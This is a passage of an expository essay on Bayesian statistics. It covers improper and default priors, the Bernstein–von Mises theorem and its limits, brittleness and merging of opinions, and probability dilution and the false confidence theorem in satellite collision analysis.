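The prior for stopping at the first head rises so steeply near p = 0 that the area under it is infinite, which makes it improper. Jeffreys's rule produces many improper priors. For the mean of a bell curve with known spread, it gives a constant density over the whole number line. For the standard deviation σ of a bell curve with known mean, it gives 1/σ, which has infinite area both near σ = 0 and toward large σ.

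Bayes's rule does not strictly apply to an improper prior, but people can still multiply the prior by the likelihood and check whether the result has a finite total. The total is often finite, as in Gelman and Yao's experiment, where a flat prior on the effect led to an ordinary bell curve. Bernardo says that such priors should be interpreted only as functions that produce posteriors, not as probability distributions. He adds that unknown real-world quantities usually have limits, so an improper prior is a convenient stand-in for a proper one over a very large range.

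In *The formal definition of reference priors*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) examine whether this justification works. They prove that if a formal posterior has a finite total, cutting the prior off at wider and wider limits gives posteriors that approach it for any particular data. But they use an example from Fraser, Monette and Ng to show that this convergence is not enough.

The whole numbers can be arranged in a family tree in which each number n has the children 2n and 2n+1. Somebody picks a number θ and reports x, which is equally likely to be the parent of θ or either of its two children. If x is 10, then θ must be 5, 20 or 21. A flat prior over all whole numbers gives each a posterior probability of 1/3, so the posterior probability that θ is a child of x is 2/3. But for every θ above 1, x is a child of θ two times out of three, so θ is a child of x only a third of the time.

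A proper flat prior that stops at some large number N avoids this problem. However large N is, about half of the reports will be above N/2. The children of those numbers would be larger than N, so the person can correctly rule them out. The improper prior leaves out these cases, so it is a poor approximation to a flat prior with any finite limit. A prior proportional to 1/θ works much better. If x is 10, it gives the two children a combined probability of about 1/3. Berger and colleagues therefore call a prior permissible only if the posterior always has a finite total and the approximation also works on average over the data.

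People sometimes forget to check even the first condition. Cousins describes a method that physicists at the Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago, commonly used to set upper limits on rare processes. In 2002 Luc Demortier showed that the integral for the posterior was infinite with the flat prior they used. Their computers had returned finite answers only because the numerical calculation had to stop somewhere, and the answers depended on where it stopped.

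Improper priors also produce marginalisation paradoxes. Suppose measurements come from a bell curve with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and we want to know the ratio μ/σ. With the standard prior 1/σ, the posterior for the ratio depends on the data only through a single number t, and the probability distribution of t depends only on the ratio. A colleague who receives only t should therefore be able to reach the same posterior from some prior on the ratio, but Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid proved in 1972 that no such prior exists. We and the colleague must then disagree about the ratio despite agreeing about everything relevant to it, which cannot happen with proper priors. These paradoxes are common in models with several unknowns, and Bernardo regards them as proof that a model cannot have a single default prior for all questions.

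### Many unknowns at once

Jeffreys knew that his rule could fail with several unknowns. For a bell curve with unknown mean and standard deviation, it gives the prior 1/σ², although applying it to each unknown separately gives 1/σ. With m different means that share one standard deviation, it gives 1/σ^(m+1), which lowers the estimate of σ further with each additional mean. If each of many quantities is measured only twice, the estimated variance settles at about half the true value, and adding more quantities does not correct it. As Robert and colleagues describe, Jeffreys responded by using 1/σ instead.

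Priors that are harmless for each unknown separately can also amount to a strong opinion about all of them together. Bernardo mentions an example from the statistician Charles Stein, in which several unknown means have flat priors and we want the sum of their squares. Suppose there are 100 means, all of them actually zero, and we measure each once with a standard error of 1. The flat prior, which is also the Jeffreys prior here, typically gives a posterior centred near 200 with a standard deviation of about 24, although the true sum is 0. This happens because a flat prior on 100 means puts nearly all its weight on enormous sums of squares. Extremely wide bell curves, which are proper priors, give almost the same posterior, so the flat prior's infinite mass is not the cause.

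Abbott and Machta found a related problem in scientific models with many parameters. In their main example, a radioactive source contains several elements with different half-lives, and the task is to infer their decay rates from the total radiation at 26 times. The Jeffreys prior leads to a reasonable fit with three decay rates, but with 26 decay rates and the same data, it puts the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit.

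This happens because the Jeffreys prior measures volume in all directions, including those in which no feasible experiment could tell the values apart. The paper's appendix gives the simplified case of a long, thin cone. Only the position along its length noticeably affects the data, because the cone is too narrow to measure in the other 25 directions. But the volume at each position, and therefore the prior, is proportional to the 25th power of the distance from the tip. A reading of 10 standard deviations from the tip then gives an estimate of about 12, solely because of the cone's thickness in directions the data cannot detect.

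Abbott and Machta recommend the prior that maximises the information the planned experiment is expected to provide about the parameters. Adding parameters that make no visible difference leaves this prior largely unchanged, and it approaches the Jeffreys prior as the data grow without limit. But they note that some parameter combinations in real models have effects ten billion times weaker than others. Measuring these would take about 10^20 repetitions of an experiment.

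Their prior depends on how much data someone plans to collect, and for small experiments it can be very odd. One toss of a coin can provide at most one bit of information, and it provides that much only if the prior gives a probability of 1/2 to the chance of heads being exactly 0 and 1/2 to its being exactly 1. Some of Bradley's symmetries produce the same extreme prior, under which one toss makes a person certain how every later toss will land. If the second toss came out the other way, the person could not update at all. The prior is useful for designing and analysing a planned experiment, but it does not describe what an ignorant person believes about a coin.

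### Reference priors and maximum entropy

Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979, partly in response to the marginalisation paradoxes, and later developed them with James Berger. A reference prior maximises the missing information, which is roughly how much someone who started from that prior would expect to learn from repeating the experiment without limit. For one continuous unknown in a well-behaved model, this is the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, the analyst first ranks them by importance, and the method treats them in that order.

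Suppose we sample ten people from a population whose members could come from any of 100 countries, and five are French. With the Jeffreys prior for 100 categories, the estimated French share of the population is 5.5/60, or 9%. If we record only "French" and "not French", the Jeffreys prior gives 5.5/11, or 50%. The reference prior for the French share gives 50% either way, because it doesn't depend on how many categories we use for everyone else.

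That solves Bradley's problem of pooled categories, but only for one question at a time. Before any data, the reference prior for any one country's share has a mean of 1/2. In Keynes's example, someone who asked in turn about France, Ireland and Great Britain would expect each to supply half of the people, so the expected shares would add up to 1.5. Bernardo avoids contradiction by treating the three priors as answers to separate questions, so nobody is supposed to hold all three at once.

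The maximum entropy method, which Jaynes developed alongside his arguments from symmetry, assigns the most spread-out probabilities that agree with what we know. It measures spread by the entropy, the sum of −p log p over all the possibilities. If we know only the list of possibilities, the method makes them equally probable. If we also know that the average roll of a die is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the probabilities rise steadily from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six.

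Maximum entropy is a good way to add definite information without adding much else, but someone must first supply the list of possibilities. It therefore gives France a different probability on each of Keynes's two lists. For a continuous quantity, the entropy depends on the scale, so someone must also choose a starting distribution that counts as uniform, which was the original problem.

### What their makers claim

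The statisticians who developed these priors rarely claim that they represent ignorance. Dennis Lindley, a strong subjectivist, wrote that "the mistake is to think of them" as representing ignorance, in a passage that Cousins quotes. Bernardo designed many of these priors, but he agrees: "Any prior reflects some form of knowledge." He also says he would not always be prepared to bet according to the posteriors they produce, because his own beliefs may be quite different.

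*Inferential Models* (2026) says the Jeffreys density would be the natural choice if a density could represent ignorance and had to be invariant under smooth changes of scale. Whether a density can represent ignorance remains open. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) goes further and holds that no prior faithfully represents ignorance, so no posterior based on a default prior can be correct as a statement of belief.

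Berger defends noninformative priors on practical grounds. In a passage that Cousins quotes, he calls Bayesian analysis with them "the single most powerful method of statistical analysis", meaning that it is the ad hoc method most likely to give a sensible answer for a given amount of effort. He also warns against using flat priors casually, a practice he calls "pseudo-Bayes" because neither real opinions nor careful study support it.

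### Good results from small samples

The best evidence for a default prior is how often its intervals contain the true value. This rate over repeated samples is called coverage, and for a 95% interval it should ideally be 95% whatever the true value is. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that with one unknown parameter and large samples, the Jeffreys prior brings the coverage of one-sided intervals as close as possible to their posterior probability. Priors chosen for this purpose are called probability matching priors.

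The match between posterior probability and coverage can be exact even in tiny samples. For the mean of a bell curve with unknown standard deviation σ, the prior 1/σ reproduces the standard t interval, so 95% intervals contain the true mean 95% of the time even with three measurements. Jeffreys preferred this prior to the one his general rule gives, 1/σ², whose 95% intervals contain the true mean only 88% of the time with three measurements. *Possibilistic inferential models* notes that exact matching occurs in models with a suitable symmetry, and that elsewhere default priors typically match only in the limit of large samples.

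*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) compares the Jeffreys interval with several alternatives for coins and other yes-or-no outcomes. The standard method takes the observed frequency and adds and subtracts about two estimated standard errors. Its coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true chance, is surprisingly bad. With a true chance of 0.5 and 40 tosses, the coverage of its 95% interval is 91.9%. With a true chance of 0.005, coverage is 94.5% at 591 trials but 79.2% at 592. If there are no successes, the standard interval is the single point zero, however few trials there were.

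After ten trials without a success, the Jeffreys interval runs from 0 to 0.217, which is much more reasonable. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage, averaged over all possible chances of success, is very close to 95% even in quite small samples. For 40 trials or fewer, they recommend either this interval or the one Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, which uses no prior.

Coverage still varies with the true chance. The limits that Brown and colleagues publish for ten trials imply coverage of about 99% if the true chance is 0.1 and 98% if it is 0.5, but only 87% if it is 0.22. The central 95% of the posterior always leaves out chances very close to zero, so its coverage there would fall to zero. To prevent this, they adjusted the interval by hand, setting the lower limit to zero when there are no successes and the upper limit to one when there are no failures.

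These results show that the Jeffreys prior is a good default for estimating a single proportion, and that a prior can be useful even when data are scarce. But coverage is a property of a procedure over many samples, so an interval can have good coverage even if nobody believes the prior behind it. Wilson's interval has about as good coverage and uses no prior.

The prior with the best coverage can also depend on which end of the interval matters. Cousins explains that particle physicists counting rare events use a flat prior on the expected number to set an upper limit, because the resulting limits have good coverage. The same prior does not work well for lower limits. A physicist can reasonably use a different prior for each limit, but the two priors cannot both describe what the physicist believed before the experiment.

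## The Bernstein–von Mises theorem and small samples

With enough data and under fairly ordinary conditions, almost any prior leads to nearly the same posterior, and 95% intervals from that posterior contain the true value about 95% of the time. This is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Laplace published an early version in 1820, and Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises proved others in 1917 and 1931. Lucien Le Cam gave the theorem its name and a more general proof in 1953. Bayesians often cite it when critics object that the choice of prior is arbitrary.

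### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose that n independent observations come from a model with one unknown quantity θ, whose true value is θ₀. Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observations most probable. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the theorem in a form that amounts to

largest value over all B of |P(θ in B | data) − N(θ̂, 1/(n I(θ₀)))(B)| → 0

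as n grows. Here B is any set of values, N(m, v) is the bell curve with mean m and variance v, and I(θ₀) is the Fisher information from one observation. The left side is the total variation distance, the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any event. The arrow means that for large n, a sizeable disagreement becomes very unlikely. The prior affects the posterior but does not appear anywhere in the bell curve.

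For a coin, the bell curve is centred at p, the observed frequency of heads, and has a variance of p(1−p)/n, where n is the number of tosses. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the centre is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.0145. The flat prior gives a posterior with a mean of 0.6996 and, to four decimal places, the same standard deviation.

The prior drops out because the likelihood concentrates around the estimate, in a window whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A continuous prior density hardly changes across such a narrow window, so it acts like a constant and cancels in Bayes's rule. Inside the window, the logarithm of a smooth likelihood is close to a downward parabola, and the exponential of such a parabola is a bell curve.

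Each condition of the theorem protects a step in this argument:

- The number of unknowns is finite and stays fixed as the data accumulate.
- The model is correct, so that some value of θ really does generate the data.
- Different values of θ produce data that one can eventually tell apart. Otherwise the likelihood would not concentrate.
- The likelihood is smooth and the Fisher information is positive, so that the parabola has a peak.
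- The true value lies inside the range of possible values and not at its edge, which leaves room for both sides of the bell curve.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around the true value.

### How long a prior can last

Manchingal and colleagues warn that arbitrary priors can bias learning for a long time. They cite the Bernstein–von Mises theorem and a paper by Kleijn and van der Vaart, but neither supports the claim. Under the theorem, the prior's influence vanishes as the number of observations goes to infinity, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed for the prior to stop mattering in practice. Kleijn and van der Vaart study misspecified models, whose errors come from the likelihood and remain after the prior has stopped mattering.

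The claim is nevertheless true of some priors, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose half of all tosses land heads. A Beta(a, b) prior then shifts the posterior mean away from 0.5 by (a−b)/[2(a+b+n)], and the posterior standard deviation is about 1/[2√(a+b+n)]. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is about

(a−b)/√(a+b+n).

Reducing it to a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 100(a−b)² tosses.

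| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean after 50 heads in 100 | Tosses until the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.505 | about 100 |
| Beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | 0.545 | about 10,000 |
| Beta(101, 1) | 0.99 | 0.748 | about 1,000,000 |

All three priors are continuous and positive at 0.5, so the theorem applies to each of them, whether the person holding it needs a hundred tosses or a million.

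The effect of a bad prior fades much faster when there are only a few hypotheses. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) describes a bag of 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in a row, which raises the probability that it is the one that always lands heads to 0.91. A person who wrongly thought the bag held a million coins would need 24 heads in a row to pass 0.9, only 14 more, because each head doubles the odds.

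The theorem is of little use when data are few, as ten tosses without a head show. The estimated chance of heads and the estimated variance are both 0, so the bell curve collapses to a single point, just as the standard interval did. Computing the variance from the true chance instead helps little. If the true chance is 0.1, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.095 but is still centred at 0, so half of its probability falls on negative chances. The posterior gives negative chances no probability, so the total variation distance between the two is at least 0.5. A coin with a 0.1 chance of heads produces no heads in ten tosses 35% of the time.

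More tosses eventually fix this if the true chance is positive. If the true chance is exactly zero, it lies at the edge of the possible range and the theorem does not apply. The flat and Jeffreys priors can therefore keep disagreeing by a factor of nearly 2 about events that never happen. Bochkina (2022) notes in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that other versions of the theorem cover unknowns at the edge.

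### Bounds for a given number of observations

Some recent results do put numbers on the quality of the approximation. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proves that for several common kinds of model, the total variation distance is very probably no larger than about

c × d/√n,

leaving out constants and small terms. Here d is the number of unknowns and c depends on the model. The approximation is therefore good once n is much larger than c²d². Earlier proofs required n to be much larger than d³, apart from the factor for the model.

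When the unknowns are the probabilities of several categories, c is one divided by the square root of the smallest probability. For a coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses, the bound becomes small only when n is far above 1,000. For 100 equally common categories, n must be far above 980,000, compared with 97 million under the older bounds. Samples this large are enough for a good approximation, but smaller ones may also be enough.

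Katsevich also bounds the effect of the prior separately. The main term of this bound is the steepness of the log prior density near the truth, in units set by the Fisher information, divided by √n. For a fair coin and the three priors in the table, this is about 1/√n, 10/√n and 100/√n, which agrees with the direct calculation. A flat prior has no slope, so its main term is zero.

Such formulas contain the true value, so people analysing real data cannot use them directly. In *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022) derive bounds on the error of the Laplace approximation, a bell curve fitted to the peak of the posterior. These bounds depend only on the data, the model and the prior, and they hold even if the model is wrong. In one example with a single unknown, the bounds come close to the actual errors in the mean and variance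 at around 250 observations. In another, this takes a few thousand.

They also try logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. With five unknowns, the bound on the error in the mean falls well below the size of the mean at about 1,300 observations, and the corresponding bound for the variance does so at about 3,000. On a laptop, calculating the bounds for 50 sample sizes took 35 minutes with five unknowns and over eight hours with nine. The method also requires a single maximum likelihood estimate with a smooth likelihood around it. Ten tosses without a head give no such estimate on the log-odds scale, because the likelihood keeps rising as the odds of heads fall towards zero.

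Other papers extend finite-sample bounds to more complicated settings. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) covers data that arrive in stages, and *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension* (2025) covers variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a distribution that is easier to compute. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) gives bounds for models that combine a few quantities of interest with an unknown that no finite number of parameters can describe.

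Learning even a simple average can be slow when a model has many unknowns. According to *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, convergence is "ridiculously slow" in models like the one with 10,000 kinds of patient, each with its own flat prior. If 80% of every kind survive, doctors must observe about 58 patients of each kind, or 580,000 in all, to bring the estimated average within 0.01 of 0.8. With a single flat prior on the overall rate, 58 patients would be enough, although both models satisfy the theorem's conditions.

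### What more data cannot correct

Cromwell's rule is the advice never to give zero probability to something that could be true. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Someone who breaks the rule can become more certain of a wrong answer than an open-minded person is of the right one. Suppose the true proportion is 0.8. After 1,000 observations, the researcher who ruled out every proportion above 0.25 has a posterior with a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, while someone with a flat prior has a posterior around 0.8 that is 37 times as wide.

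A prior can also be positive everywhere and still never give way to the data. Suppose 60% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, half of them with yes, and the other 40% do not answer. If q is the share of those who did not answer who would have said yes, then the overall share is

0.3 + 0.4q,

which lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. More interviews of the same kind provide no evidence about q. Someone who starts with a flat prior on q, independent of the other unknowns, will have the same flat prior on q after a million interviews. Their 95% interval for the overall share will settle at 0.31 to 0.69. Someone with a Beta(10, 1) prior on q will settle on an average of 0.66, and no amount of the same data will bring the two together.

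Statisticians call q a non-identified parameter. The economists Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide showed in 2012 that in such problems, Bayesian intervals tend to end up inside the range the data allow, while intervals designed for coverage span all of it. If the true share in the survey were 0.305, the interval from 0.31 to 0.69 would miss it in almost every large sample.

This case supports the critics most clearly, because the data show only that the share is between 0.3 and 0.7, and any preference within that range comes from the prior. A careful Bayesian can report this separately, but readers can't see it from the posterior alone. Some parameters in Abbott and Machta's models are nearly non-identified, since no feasible experiment could measure them.

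### Wrong models

When no value of θ generates the data, the posterior usually concentrates around the value that comes closest, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior still approaches a bell curve around this value and that the prior's influence again disappears, but the curve can have the wrong width.

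In their example, the model is a bell curve with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, while the true standard deviation is σ. With n observations, the 95% posterior interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of their average. To contain the true mean 95% of the time, it would have to extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true mean 67% of the time, and if σ is 5, only 30%. If σ is 0.5, the figure is more than 99.9%, so the interval is wider than necessary. These percentages do not depend on n, so more data make the interval narrower but no more likely to contain the true mean.

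The width is wrong because it depends on the noise the model assumes, while the average varies from sample to sample according to the real noise. An analyst could avoid the error in this example by treating the standard deviation as another unknown, but doing the same for every assumption in a complicated model is harder. Bochkina reviews several ways of changing the posterior to improve inference when the model is wrong.

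An analyst may also estimate a model's parameters correctly and still get other quantities wrong. Owhadi and colleagues consider someone who fits a bell curve to data from a distribution with a different shape. The posterior converges on the right mean and standard deviation. The fitted curve gives a probability of about two in a billion for an observation at least six standard deviations from the mean, but some distributions with the same mean and standard deviation give 1/36, 14 million times as much. They admit that even moderate amounts of data would expose such an extreme mismatch. A distribution with slightly heavier tails than a bell curve would be harder to detect, and the probability of rare disasters depends on those tails.

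### Infinitely many unknowns

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem assumes a fixed number of unknowns, but learning the whole shape of a distribution can require infinitely many. In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that, if the data can distinguish the possibilities, the posterior converges on the truth for every possible truth outside an exceptional set to which the prior gives zero probability. This set is empty for a coin with a flat prior, but with infinitely many unknowns it can contain almost all the possibilities of interest.

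In 1963 David Freedman constructed an example with whole-number observations in which the posterior converges on a particular wrong distribution, even though the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every distribution over the whole numbers, including the true one. Two years later, he proved that when the observations can take infinitely many values, the posterior fails to converge on the truth for most combinations of a prior and a true distribution, using "most" in a topological rather than a probabilistic sense. In 1986 Freedman and Persi Diaconis found failures with much less artificial priors. They showed that when one quantity is measured repeatedly and the distribution of the errors is unknown, the posterior can keep moving between two wrong values for ever.

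Posteriors can still converge on the truth when the prior covers infinitely many unknowns. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that they do if the prior gives positive probability to the distributions within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. Freedman's example meets only a weaker condition. Mathematicians have since verified Schwartz's condition for many priors that statisticians use, and have worked out how fast the posteriors converge. But with infinitely many unknowns, a prior that is open-minded in the everyday sense, giving some probability to everything near the truth, may not be enough.

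### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues ask how far the posterior can move when the prior or the model changes slightly. In one example, we want to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single, very precise observation of 0.5. Model A contains one distribution for every θ between 0 and 1. Almost all of the distribution lies near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. With a flat prior on θ, the expected mean is 0.5 both before and after the observation.

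Model B is identical except in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where every distribution with θ below 0.999 has its density divided by a billion. The models are very close in total variation distance because they differ only on this interval. But the observation falls inside the gap, so it is far more probable if θ is above 0.999 than if θ is below it. The posterior probability that θ is above 0.999 rises to over 99%, and the expected mean moves close to 1. A similar gap in the other distributions would move it close to 0.

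Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove much more general results in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*. One result concerns priors that give the same distribution for the mean, the average square, the average cube and so on, up to any finite number of such averages. If the measurements are precise enough, these priors can give posterior means anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1, no matter how many observations there are. Owhadi and his coauthors note that this does not happen when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin, or when the priors differ in only finitely many respects.

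An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a prior with a gap exactly where the data later fall. Owhadi and colleagues answer that every search for the worst prior in a class depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the standard way of checking how sensitive a posterior is to the prior. That reply is fair if the aim is a guarantee against the worst case, but the worst case is still unlikely, because the observation will almost never fall in a gap that was placed before seeing the data.

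Owhadi and colleagues also address the objection that these priors make the observed data absurdly improbable, by limiting how improbable the data can be. Their example concerns the probability that an outcome exceeds 3/4, when all priors agree that the mean of the distribution is 3/8 on average. Before any data, the highest probability that any such prior can give is 0.5. If all distributions in the model must give the data exactly the same probability, the maximum stays at 0.5, but then nobody can learn anything from the data. If the probability of the data may differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, the highest posterior probability is 0.8. With a factor of 10, it is 0.99.

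Small differences can build up as data accumulate. If the probability of each data point can differ from the reference value by only 10%, the same calculation gives a highest value of 0.87 after ten points and over 0.999 after 50. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness. A person can learn only if some hypotheses make the data more probable than others do, but this also allows changes to the hypotheses to alter the conclusion.

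The result about fixed averages is less alarming in practice because it can require extremely precise measurements. The 2015 paper gives a formula for a lower bound on the highest posterior mean after one observation. If a uniform prior fixes only the opinion about the mean, the formula guarantees a value above 0.9 when the measurement is accurate to about one part in a million. If the prior fixes ten averages, the required accuracy is about 10⁻⁴⁴, which no instrument could reach. The instability might also appear with less accurate measurements, but the formula does not guarantee it.

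Robustness also depends on how the distance between models is measured. Changing the probability of a very improbable event barely changes the total variation distance, but it can change the posterior a lot if that event is observed, because Bayes's rule divides by its probability. Owhadi and colleagues note that a stricter distance based on Kullback–Leibler divergence restores a form of robustness, in which the posterior is stable for most data sets, though not all. Their results are a good reason to test whether conclusions hold when the model changes, and to prefer simpler models when little is known, but they do not show that ordinary Bayesian analyses usually give arbitrary answers.

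### Merging of opinions

People with different priors may come to agree even if nobody knows which model is true. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people see the same evidence and agree beforehand about which events have zero probability, each is certain that the difference between their probabilities for all future events will shrink to zero. The theorem does not require independent observations or a smooth likelihood.

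The friends who expected different shares of films to pass the Bechdel test satisfy this condition, because their Beta priors all spread probability over the same range. Two people can both seem reasonable and still not satisfy it. For example, someone certain that a coin is fair gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.5, while someone with a flat prior gives that frequency probability 0. If the coin is fair, their predictions for the next toss will converge, but they will never agree about whether the frequency is exactly 0.5. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data agreement requires, so two people with ten observations between them cannot count on agreeing.

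The philosopher Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that such theorems count against Bayesians, because they leave Bayesians no room to doubt that they will eventually succeed. Suppose someone sees an endless series of heads and tails, one result at a time, and wants to know whether it will eventually settle into a repeating pattern. The person is open-minded in the sense that, whatever has happened so far, some further results would raise their credence in a pattern above 0.5 and others would lower it below 0.5. We can then build a series that alternates between the two kinds of results, so that the credence keeps moving above and below 0.5 forever. Belot showed that the person fails on most series, in the topological sense of "most" that Freedman used. Yet before seeing any results, the person gives the whole set of such series a probability of zero.

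A Bayesian can answer that topology does not measure how likely a series is, and that the possibility of constructing a misleading series is no reason to expect failure. This is a good answer for someone who knows that the results come from something like a coin, but someone who knows nothing about their source has no such grounds for being certain of success. Adam Elga replied in 2016 that this certainty depends on applying additivity to infinite lists of possibilities, which de Finetti had rejected. Bayesians who require additivity only for finite lists can doubt that they will converge, but they lose the general guarantee of convergence that made the theorems an answer to worries about the prior.

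## How poor data can produce high confidence

When two satellites are about to pass each other, poor tracking data can raise the Bayesian probability that they will miss. Engineers call this probability dilution. It follows from additivity, which requires the probabilities of a collision and a miss to sum to one, so poor data that lower the first must raise the second.

### Probability dilution

When two objects in orbit are due to pass close together, operators must decide whether to move one of them. The standard calculation works in the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion. Tracking data give an estimate of one object's position relative to the other, and the two collide if the true distance between them is less than their combined radius, R. Suppose the tracking errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction. As *False confidence, non-additive beliefs,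 and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out, the usual method amounts to a posterior from a flat prior on the relative position. That posterior is a bell curve with the same σ, centred on the estimate. If the estimated miss distance is zero, the probability of a collision is

1 − exp(−R²/2σ²).

The collision probability is 0.39 when σ equals R, 0.005 when σ is 10R and 0.00005 when σ is 100R. The best estimate is a direct hit in all three cases, yet the probability of a safe pass rises from 0.61 to 0.99995 as the tracking gets worse. This happens because the posterior spreads over a larger area, so less of it lies inside the fixed collision zone.

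For a given σ, no other estimate produces a higher probability of collision. An operator whose tracking error is 10R will therefore be at least 99.5% confident of safety, whatever the data show. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains that errors this large are normal. Satellites are metres across, while tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres when predicting more than a week ahead.

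They add that the same arithmetic would make sense if the satellites moved at random. If a tumbling satellite is on a collision course and its thruster fires in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely, but a poorer measurement of its position has no such effect because it doesn't move the satellite.

### A threshold that poor data cannot reach

Operators know about dilution and treat even small probabilities of collision as dangerous. When Balch and his coauthors wrote, NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis group classed a pass as high risk if that probability exceeded 0.00044.

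When σ is much larger than R, the chance that this rule fails to catch a head-on collision is about equal to the threshold divided by the highest collision probability that the data could produce. This is because the estimated miss distance exceeds d with probability exp(−d²/2σ²), and an estimate of d reduces the calculated collision probability from that maximum by the same factor.

| Tracking error σ | Highest possible probability of collision | Head-on collisions caught at a threshold of 0.00044 | Caught at 0.0001 |
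|---|---|---|---|
| 10R | 0.005 | 91% | 98% |
| 20R | 0.00125 | 65% | 92% |
| 50R | 0.0002 | 0% | 50% |
| 100R | 0.00005 | 0% | 0% |

Balch and colleagues report the same 91% and 65% from simulations. With the higher threshold, the rule detects no collisions when the tracking error exceeds 33.74R, where R is the combined radius of the two objects. If R is five metres, the rule cannot detect a collision unless the tracking error is below about 170 metres. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raises the limit to 71R.

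### The false confidence theorem

Balch and his coauthors proved that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem, in the version published in 2019, covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution for an unknown θ, provided that the distribution has a density with a finite peak. Choose any true value of θ and any two numbers α and p between 0 and 1. Then there is a set A of values that does not contain the true one, for which

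P(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p.

The outer probability is taken over repeated samples of data from the true θ. For example, with α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, there is a false claim to which the method gives at least 99% probability in at least 99% of samples.

The proof starts with the height of the density's peak. This height varies with the data, but some η is large enough that the peak stays at or below it with probability at least p. Whenever it does, a region of size α/η around the true value has a probability of at most α, because a region's probability cannot exceed its size times the height of the peak. By additivity, everything outside the region then has a probability of at least 1 − α, even though the true value lies inside.

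For example, a flat prior on a fair coin's chance of heads can lead to high confidence in the false claim that this chance lies outside the interval from 0.498 to 0.502. After ten tosses, the posterior density at 0.5 is at most 2.7, so the claim has a probability of about 99% or more whatever the results.

The proof does not depend on the prior or on Bayes's rule, so a better prior cannot solve the problem in general. But which false claim gets a high probability depends on the true value and the amount of data. After a million tosses of the fair coin, the claim that the chance of heads lies outside 0.498 to 0.502 will usually have a probability below 1%, and only a claim that excludes a much narrower interval will still get a high probability. The theorem is therefore compatible with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior eventually concentrates around the true value.

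### The validity criterion

Ryan Martin, one of the theorem's authors, and Chuanhai Liu had earlier proposed a standard that rules out false confidence. Under the Martin–Liu validity criterion, a method must satisfy

P(the method gives A a belief of at least 1 − α) ≤ α

for every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1. A false claim may thus get 95% belief in at most 5% of repeated samples. Belief in this sense need not be additive, so someone can have little belief in a collision and little belief in a safe pass.

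An ordinary confidence region can meet the criterion. If a region contains the true value in at least 95% of samples, we can assign a belief of 0.95 to every claim that holds throughout the region and 0 to every other claim. A false claim then gets 0.95 only when the region does not contain the true value, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

Martin's review, *Possibilistic inferential models*, describes a method that gives finer grades of belief. An inferential model, in Martin's general sense, is any rule that turns data into lower and upper probabilities for claims about an unknown. The possibilistic kind works in three steps:

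1. For each value of θ, divide the probability of the data under that value by their highest probability under any value. This ratio is the relative likelihood.
2. Calculate how often data from θ would have a relative likelihood as low as the observed one, or lower. This number, π(θ), is a p-value for θ, and it equals 1 at the maximum likelihood estimate.
3. Define the possibility of a claim as the largest π(θ) among the values that make it true. The belief in the claim is 1 minus the possibility of its negation.

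Such a model is valid because, if θ is the true value, π(θ) is at most α in no more than a fraction α of samples. A false claim can get a belief of 1 − α or more only if π is at most α for every value outside the claim. The true value is one of these, so this happens in no more than a fraction α of samples.

For the satellites, π falls as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the estimated position. If the estimated miss distance is 5R, the nearest position at which the satellites would collide is 4R from the estimate. The table compares the Bayesian probabilities that Balch and his coauthors calculated with the results of Martin's method.

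| Tracking error σ | Bayesian probability of collision | Possibility of collision | Belief in a safe pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6R | 0.0021 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 3.5R | 0.0147 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 20R | 0.0012 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
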